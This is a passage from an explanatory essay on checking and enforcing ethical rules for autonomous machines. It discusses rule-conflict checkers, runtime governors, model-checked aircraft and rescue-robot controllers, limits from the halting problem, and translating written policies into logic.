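Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, used a language model to fill in some of this common knowledge. The model produced 103 possible relations between names in the nine rule sets, such as that two events can't happen at once. The ethicist, lawyer, philosopher and psychologist reviewed them and accepted 53 by majority. With these added, the checker found seven more redundant rules and six vacuous conflicts, five of them in the hospital triage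 system. The earlier check had found no vacuous conflicts because it lacked these relations.

At least some of these conflicts come from the rule language. One triage rule reads "when MeetingUser then ExamineState". Because the rule gives no time limit, the language requires the examination to happen at the moment of the meeting. If the two can't coincide, the system breaks the rule every time it meets someone. A nurse would take the same instruction to mean shortly after the meeting, and adding "within 10 minutes" to the rule solves the problem.

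The checker also misses conflicts that depend on something the machine will be forced to do later. Suppose that at 2:00 a robot has these duties:

- It must fetch a drink from the kitchen by 2:10.
- It must stay out of the kitchen until 2:05, because the floor is wet.
- It must lock the kitchen from outside before 2:05, and then stay out for 15 minutes.

Whenever the robot locks the door, it can't fetch the drink in time. But at 2:00 the 15-minute ban hasn't started, so the checker doesn't count the drink as blocked. Feng and colleagues left such cases for future work, so a report of no conflicts doesn't prove that there are none.

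A missing rule, such as one for when a visitor collapses in the corridor, is even harder to detect, because someone has to describe the bad outcome before the checker can test for it.

The checker also doesn't check whether a priority is right. If the writers accidentally told the robot to open the curtains unless the user was *dressed*, the rule would be consistent, so the checker would report nothing unless someone had listed exposing an undressed user as a concern.

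### Conflicts in first drafts

The teams had reviewed the 233 rules by hand before the audit, and some of the systems were already well developed. First drafts can be much worse. In the follow-up paper by Feng and colleagues, a lawyer and a doctor wrote rules for a robot that supports people with dementia. They worked systematically through everything the robot could do, but had no checker. Their 57 rules contained 24 conflicts (22 of them vacuous) and 12 redundancies.

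A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 26 rules for the same robot using the checker and removed every conflict. This took at least twice as long as using the systematic method without the checker. They had earlier written 19 rules for an app for patients with chronic lung disease, without a checker or any systematic method, and those had no conflicts either. But the 19 rules covered fewer of the app's capabilities, and each called for a separate response.

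With only two systems and two pairs of writers, the experiment can't show which difference mattered most. The number of rules is a plausible cause, since 19 rules form 171 pairs and 57 rules form 1,596, too many for the lawyer and the doctor to check by hand. A designer can easily avoid contradictions by writing only a few rules, but then the machine will have no guidance in many situations.

### Tools that help people repair rules

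The checker's early diagnoses listed everything the machine could measure at each moment in a conflict, about 25 items on average, and non-technical writers found them hard to use. The version by Kolyakov and colleagues shows only the measurements that the conflicting rules mention. In one of their examples, a rule writer needs to see only that the smoke alarm has gone off while a person is lying on the floor and hasn't agreed to a call to the emergency services.

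Kolyakov and colleagues tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. On average, they took 43% less time to understand and resolve a conflict than with the old version, and 52% less for a gap in the rules. The sample is tiny, each person worked on different problems with each version, and part of the time saved came from a feature that completes names as people type. The new diagnosis for gaps also lists rules that mention the relevant events, but this was less helpful when the list was long, because people still had to read nearly all the rules.

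*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to explain conflicts between rules. In its example, one rule requires a robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a user's fall, while another forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. A model checker finds the conflict but reports it only as a list of events and clock ticks. The language model turns this list into a description of the situation, names the rules involved and suggests two ways to fix them.

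Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried to repair rule sets in which the researchers had planted errors. With the language model, both groups fixed all four errors, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without it, each group fixed only two before the 25-minute limit. Both groups used the language model first, so any practice effect should have helped their manual attempts. Some of the model's suggestions had faulty syntax.

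The study measured how quickly the groups removed conflicts, but not whether the repaired rules were good. A group could remove the conflict in seconds by deleting the rule that requires the emergency call. Any repair generated by a language model also puts one duty ahead of another, and an expert with a few minutes left may accept the first one that passes the check.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

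Once the rules are ready, a governor has to apply them. In April 2026, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, presented one for a robot that guides diabetes patients through diet and exercise at a rehabilitation centre. It has nine rules. The one for training sessions says roughly this:

1. If the patient isn't exercising, show the next exercise after a minute.
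2. Unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage the patient.
3. Unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask on the screen how the patient wants to continue.
4. Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and the governor picked the expected duty every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average, of which evaluating the rules took only 1.68. They also tried artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses and found that evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which is tractable.

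The tests show that the program follows the rules as written, but the rules may still be wrong. An exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply too, so if a patient finishes every repetition but gets hurt, the rule requires the robot to show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues say they chose this order so that the robot wouldn't interrupt sessions needlessly, and that the robot's main program should deal with severe problems. But the governor's instructions override tasks the main program has already planned, so the designers would have to make sure the governor doesn't cancel a call for help.

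The governor also relies on people to remove conflicts between rules beforehand. For example, a patient may want the door closed for privacy during training when the room is dangerously warm. After several rounds of interviews with four experts, the researchers settled on a rule that makes the robot ask permission to keep the door open. If the patient refuses, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse instead of starting the session.

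The tests used simulated conditions, so they don't show how often the robot would misjudge whether a patient was tired or in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the training rule on a real humanoid robot, but that version doesn't yet handle time limits.

### Is the logic or the rule set to blame?

Most of the conflicts in these audits would exist even without formal logic. A human carer given the two curtain instructions would also be unable to follow both at 2:10. The teams in the 2024 audit resolved their conflicts by changing the rules and definitions, not the logic. The triage rule is an exception, because its conflict came from how the language treats time, much as Chisholm's paradox comes from how standard deontic logic represents duties.

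Language model developers write specifications in ordinary English and train the models to follow them. If formal logic were the main cause of contradictions, these specifications should contain few.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions by generating more than 410,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored how far each answer favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

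Zhang and colleagues then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges. In 9.7% of the cases where the five models disagreed most, the judges' majority verdict was that all five answers broke or might break the specification, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. If five very different answers all seem to break the rules, there may be no answer that obeys them. For instance, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid helping with dangerous activities. When a user requests risky information for a plausible research purpose, either helping or refusing can violate the specification.

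The researchers designed the requests to force difficult choices, so the 9.7% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary conversations expose a contradiction. All five models can also make mistakes when a good answer exists. The judges often interpreted the specification differently, and any two agreed on only about 67% to 77% of answers. Still, the examples show that people write conflicting principles in plain English too.

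A language model given two conflicting principles still produces an answer, whereas a governor using standard deontic logic would derive that everything is obligatory. But another model trained on the same specification may give the opposite answer, and the specification doesn't establish which is right.

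## What has been proved about governors, shown by verification studies

Removing the conflicts from a set of rules doesn't show that a machine will follow them. That takes a proof about the machine, and such a proof always has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". For a governor, the assumptions are usually these:

- The rules express what people want and are consistent. (In SDL, inconsistent rules would make every action provably permissible.)
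- The model of the world includes every event that could affect the property.
- The facts that reach the governor are true, which Arkin's team considered a major assumption.
- The list of options includes an acceptable one whenever there is one.
- The program on the machine behaves like the one in the proof, and the motors do what it tells them.

Verification studies differ a good deal in how many of these they leave untested.

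### An aircraft with only bad options

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a program that makes the high-level decisions for an unmanned civilian aircraft. They presented the paper in 2013 and published a longer study in 2016.

The program normally uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air, the aviation equivalent of traffic law. If no such plan applies, or the one it tried isn't working, it requests more from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. The designers have ranked those concerns by how bad a violation would be.

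Suppose the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places to land:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

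The program compares the worst violations first. It rejects the field with people because of a violation at rank 5. The other two plans tie at rank 4, so the program moves down to rank 3. Only the field with power lines has a violation at that rank, so the aircraft lands on the road. As with the levels that Hatschka and colleagues used for Pac-Man, no number of minor violations can outweigh a serious one. But the ranking ignores degree, so a slight risk of hitting someone counts the same as a near certainty.

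The team ran a model checker on a different scenario, in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The aircraft can then:

- turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2);
- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4);
- make an emergency landing, which carries the same risk and also involves flying below 500 feet (rank 2) and perhaps hitting something on the ground (rank 3).

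The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so it covered every order in which the aircraft might try these plans. It confirmed one property for each of the four concerns. For collisions with aircraft, the property is roughly this:

```
□( B concern(hit_aircraft) → B others_violate(hit_aircraft) )
```

Here □ means "always" and B means "the program believes". In words, whenever the program chooses a plan it believes risks hitting an aircraft, it believes that every other plan it hasn't tried carries that risk too. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer, and the model had 54 states.

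These four properties don't quite prove that the program picks the best plan. Once turning left has failed, both remaining plans risk a collision, so a program that immediately chose the emergency landing would also satisfy all four. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can prove that the chosen plan is the best one.

Such a proof also cannot show that the ranking is right. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on into a manned aircraft that is crossing the runway. It should turn left, and in the paper's account it does. But the program listing printed in the paper has the ranks in reverse order, presumably by mistake, with damage to the aircraft itself as the worst outcome. With those ranks, the program would carry straight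 on, and it would still always choose the least bad plan according to its ranking. A separate test could catch the error, for instance by checking that the aircraft never heads for the other plane while it can turn left.

The 2013 check varied which plans succeeded. Dennis (2023), in a set of slides called *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, describes two other ways the team explored the aircraft's situations. First, they varied which of a fixed set of plans were available, and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in. Second, they gave the program nameless plans with every combination of violations, and checked that it always chose the least unethical plan. The second result is more useful because it applies to any plan a planner might produce, as long as the plan's violations are on the list.

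The number of cases rises quickly, though. Four concerns allow 16 combinations of violations per plan, so three plans allow 4,096. Nallur reports that verifying four properties took four days in the 2016 study. Engineers can wait that long for a check before the aircraft flies, but that is too slow if the aircraft has to repeat the check in the air whenever its rules change.

### The rescue robot on a grid

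Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the same model checker to the robot that had tried to keep two people out of a hole. The checker goes through every possible run of a Java program directly, so engineers don't need to build a separate model of it. The robot's controller was in Python, so the team rewrote it in Java. A real room has infinitely many positions, so they replaced it with a grid of 25 squares with the hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could reach any square in a single move.

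The rewritten controller predicts what each move would do to the people and to the robot. It gives each outcome a score, such as 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. It keeps the moves with the lowest total score for the people, then narrows these to the ones that are best for the robot. If several are left, the robot takes the one that ends closest to its goal.

The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't confirm that the people never fell into the hole, because one of them sometimes did. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which could leave the hole between the robot and the second person. The team did verify that a person in danger doesn't fall in if the robot has a safe path to them.

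The team also calculated probabilities, which the Verifiable Autonomy project (2014) recorded in an online notebook. The first version of the controller scored each move by the worst outcome for any human. If one person was going to fall whatever the robot did, saving the other didn't improve the score, so the controller didn't favour a rescue. The probability that the first person would fall was 12.5%, and the probability that both would fall was 6.25%. The team then changed the score to the sum of the outcomes for both people, and the first person's probability of falling dropped to zero. The revised model had 58 states, and each calculation took a few milliseconds.

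The published paper almost certainly reverses one of these results. It gives 71.875% as the probability that the second person falls into the hole, but in the notebook the team asked the software for the probability that the second person would *never* fall. The probability of a fall is therefore about 28%. The calculation was right, but the paper left out the negation when describing the result in English.

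The grid also left out the problem that made the real robot fail, which was that it wasted time switching between the two people. The robot in the grid can reach any square in one move, so it can't lose time this way, and no proof about the grid could have predicted the failure.

To get a result that didn't depend on the grid, the team checked the controller's choices in isolation. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, and a collision for either. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 across all four actions. The checker confirmed, for example, that the controller selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for the other three. Checking one such property took almost two hours.

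Even this result covers only one choice at a time. Dennis and colleagues point out that the controller can't detect when a move will leave it with only unethical options.

### Contexts that nobody foresaw

Nallur objects that proofs like the one about the aircraft assume a single context, which the designers have foreseen, and a single applicable plan. Nallur is mistaken about plans, since the aircraft check compares several, but right about the context. In 2013, the team assumed that the aircraft is always in exactly one known context, such as taxiing or landing, and that each context has its own ranking of concerns.

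If two contexts overlap, their rankings may leave gaps. Suppose that in one context hitting an animal is worse than damaging the aircraft, and in another hitting a parked car is worse than damaging the aircraft. If the aircraft is in both contexts at once, it has no ranking between the animal and the car. The 2013 paper notes this problem and leaves it for future work.

Unlisted harms are a more serious gap. If a low pass over a stadium might cause a stampede, but stampedes aren't among the listed concerns, the planner has no label for them and the program treats the pass as harmless. The proof with nameless plans doesn't help, because it covers unfamiliar combinations of harms only when each harm is listed.

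In 2018, Dennis and Fisher had already proposed a design that addresses part of the objection. A central "arbiter" compares the options using reports from separate modules, each of which assesses one consideration, such as safety or privacy. Engineers can verify the arbiter without verifying the modules. If the hospital buys a robot with a better camera, the proof about the arbiter still holds, and only the safety module needs new tests.

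The separation makes errors easier to trace, but it doesn't make the evidence more accurate. A verified arbiter would not have helped the robot arm that Waldner and colleagues tested, which broke the law mostly because it misjudged where the cube was.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, took a similar approach with real robots. They put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer, used Asimov's laws as a simple ethical code for testing, and verified the part of the layer that makes the decisions. They wrote that part in a Python-based language linked to the model checker, so they did not have to rewrite the controller by hand, as had been necessary in 2015. In their view, nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but it is possible to show that it acts for the right reasons. This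 weaker guarantee would still help investigators after an accident, especially since the layer logs its decisions. If they know that the robot followed its ethical code, they can concentrate on the information it acted on.

### What a proof should establish

Once the people affected by a machine have approved its rules, engineers can prove that the program follows them. But Dennis also recommends testing particular scenarios and running sanity checks to confirm, for example, that safety and the law always take priority.

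The smart home that wouldn't turn on the lights for an evacuation shows why the extra checks matter. In Dennis's version, having the lights on scores −1 and people's safety scores 10. Both numbers look reasonable enough to approve, and they cause trouble only in combination with the home's rule against intending any harm. One could prove that the home obeys that rule and still find, on checking, that people can't leave during a fire.

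Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, likewise argue that asking people for their values isn't enough to guarantee that a system is correct. They add that some dilemmas have no agreed solution, which makes it hard to decide what to prove. Researchers can still prove that a machine follows a stated order of priority. For example, Mermet, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, starts with an ethical rule that ranks conflicting moral rules and derives properties that a prover can check. Even people who disagree about the ranking can then be sure which one the machine uses.

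### Machines that learn

The designers of the aircraft and the rescue robot wrote down how each program makes its choices. A machine that learns from experience has no such description, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) identifies learning as a likely limit on both formal verification and testing, especially if the machine learns new ethical principles.

A model checker can still examine what a machine has learned if the machine has stopped learning and its world is small enough to write down as states, actions and probabilities. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published a method for this in 2024. In their logic, which is related to the one in the 2006 hospital demonstration, an agent ought to do whatever all its best options have in common. The best options are those with the highest expected value. One algorithm checks whether the agent has the obligations its designers intended, and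 another changes the agent's policy to meet them. For example, if a taxi's rewards make speeding its best option, the taxi has no obligation in this logic to keep to the speed limit, and the check would show the designer that the rewards are wrong.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses the same logic during learning. The agent looks for the policy that does best at its task while satisfying a deontic formula. The method provably reaches a local maximum, meaning that no small change to the policy would improve it, although a very different policy might be better. Both guarantees depend on the model of the world, so they no longer apply if passengers or pedestrians behave differently from the model.

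*Formal Raising* (2026), published in October, describes related work by Priya and Rao, who combine deontic logic with operators for time to express requirements on a whole system, such as fairness and explainability. As an illustration, a rule that a bank's program must explain every refusal of a loan might look like this, where ◇ means "at some point from now on":

```
□( refused → O ◇ explained )
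```

The formula is weaker than most customers would want because it sets no deadline. A bank could keep postponing its explanation without ever provably breaking the rule. Requiring an explanation within 30 days would need a logic that can count days.

*Formal Raising* proposes applying ethical verification throughout a system's development, or "raising". Repeated checks make sense for a system that learns, because each round of training can undo what an earlier check established. If the system kept learning after release, the checks would have to continue too. Someone would still have to decide which properties to check, and a property badly translated at the start would stay wrong at every stage.

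### The argument from the halting problem

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that no single tool can determine, for every program, whether it will behave well.

The example is a version of the trolley problem. An engineer with a criminal past, who says she has reformed, has written the software for a new railway switch and hands over the full source code. A robot guard has to release her if the software is safe, and keep her in custody if some input, such as a particular date, would send a trolley towards people working on the track. Nothing is hidden or random, and one of the two choices is clearly right.

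The guard's task is a form of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve this in every case, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose a program H always correctly answers whether a program P stops when it runs on an input y.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives a program P, it uses H to find out whether P stops when P's own code is the input. If the answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, D stops.
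3. Now run D on its own code. If D stops, H must have answered no, so H was wrong. If D never stops, H must have answered yes, so H was wrong again.

H therefore can't exist.

Even if the engineer promised that her software always finishes quickly, which rules out endless loops, the guard still could not always judge it. She could take any program P and write switch software that counts the characters in its input, runs P for that many steps, and diverts the trolley if P stops within them. Every run would be quick, but the software would divert the trolley on some input if and only if P eventually stops. A guard that could always judge such software could therefore also solve the halting problem.

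*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) describes a similar limit for agents in general. It represents an ethical code as a set of good histories, and verification as deciding whether an agent's behaviour will always stay within that set.

The proof is correct, and faster computers make no difference to it. However, it rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases that defeat a given method might be rare and artificial, and that rules of thumb can settle the question for many programs. Even the guard has a partial solution if every run is quick. It can try all possible inputs in turn and will eventually catch any saboteur, but it will hold an honest engineer forever.

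The argument also doesn't apply to a system with a fixed, finite set of states, because a checker can visit them all. The aircraft model had 54 states. Checking every state is impractical for most software, since one kilobyte of memory alone has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, but the studies above used models small enough to get definite answers.

More importantly, nobody has to accept arbitrary programs. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that regulators require producers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. The guard would then release the engineer only if her proof passed, and checking a finished proof always terminates. Some safe programs would fail because nobody had found a proof for them, but an honest engineer can simplify her program until she has one. A saboteur can't produce a valid proof of a false claim.

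A governor can be designed in the same way, with a decidable logic, a fixed list of actions, and rules that can't change without a new proof. The halting problem matters more if a governor has to judge other programs, as it might for an agent that downloads and runs unfamiliar code. That governor needs to refuse code that lacks a proof, or run it somewhere it can do no harm.

Englert and colleagues worry that governments might use their theorem to excuse war crimes by autonomous weapons as mathematically unavoidable. It would be a bad excuse, because the theorem doesn't force anybody to deploy a weapon whose behaviour they couldn't verify. (They think it best never to develop such weapons at all.)

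### From English into formulas

Nobody can write down the behaviour of a large language model as a short list of rules, so the model is a poor candidate for the kind of proof used for the aircraft. A governor can still check each answer or action that the model proposes. In 2025, Amazon Web Services released a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. Software translates a company's written policy into logical formulas, which the company's staff can review. When a customer asks a question, a language model translates the question and the proposed answer into formulas, and a solver works out whether the answer follows from the policy or contradicts it.

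The solver proves that one set of formulas does or doesn't follow from another. This is useful because a solver, unlike a language model, doesn't make mistakes in long chains of reasoning. But the proof covers only that answer and depends on an accurate translation into formulas. The service has separate results for contradictory premises, ambiguous translations and problems that are too complex, so its designers evidently expected the same difficulties as the builders of governors.

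Suppose a hospital's policy is that the robot may give a painkiller only if the patient has no recorded allergy. Several things can go wrong:

- "Only if" can turn into "if". The correct formula is P(give) → ¬allergy, where P means "permissible". The reversed formula, ¬allergy → P(give), would permit another dose for any patient without an allergy, even one who had a dose five minutes ago.
- A missing record can turn into a clean one. The 2013 aircraft program had a rule like this, which counted everything as well unless the program believed that the brakes had failed. If the brake sensor had stopped reporting, the program would have carried on with the take-off.
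- The same thing can end up with two names, such as "painkiller" in the policy and "ibuprofen" in the request. As with the rule sets that Feng and colleagues audited, somebody has to add the connection.

Experts make mistakes of this kind too. In words, the property that Dennis and colleagues verified for the rescue robot in 2015 is that it is always the case that *if* a person is in danger and the robot has a safe path, the person doesn't fall. In the printed formula, the brackets put "always" around the conditions alone:

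```
printed:   □( danger ∧ path ) → □ ¬fallen
intended:  □( ( danger ∧ path ) → □ ¬fallen )
```

Read strictly, the printed formula applies only if the person is in danger at every moment, including the start. Nobody on the grid is in danger at the start, so the formula is true of any robot, even one that never moves. This may be just a slip in the printed version, and the team may have given the checker the correct formula. But a model checker would report success for either formula.

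People can catch many such errors in a policy because it stays the same long enough to test. A nurse who can't read formulas can still go through a dozen imaginary patients and point out where the program gives the wrong verdict. Staff can't check every customer message this way. If one translation in a hundred were wrong, an assistant that handled 10,000 messages a day would produce 100 proofs about things the customers hadn't said. Translating each message several times and comparing the results would catch random slips, but not a misunderstanding that all the translations shared.

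The risk is smaller if the governor checks actions instead of sentences. Before the robot gives an injection, the software could require the language model to fill in a form with the patient's number, the drug and the dose. The governor can copy those values into its formulas without interpreting any English. The language model may still enter the wrong patient's number, in which case the governor would prove that the injection is safe for a different patient from the one receiving it.
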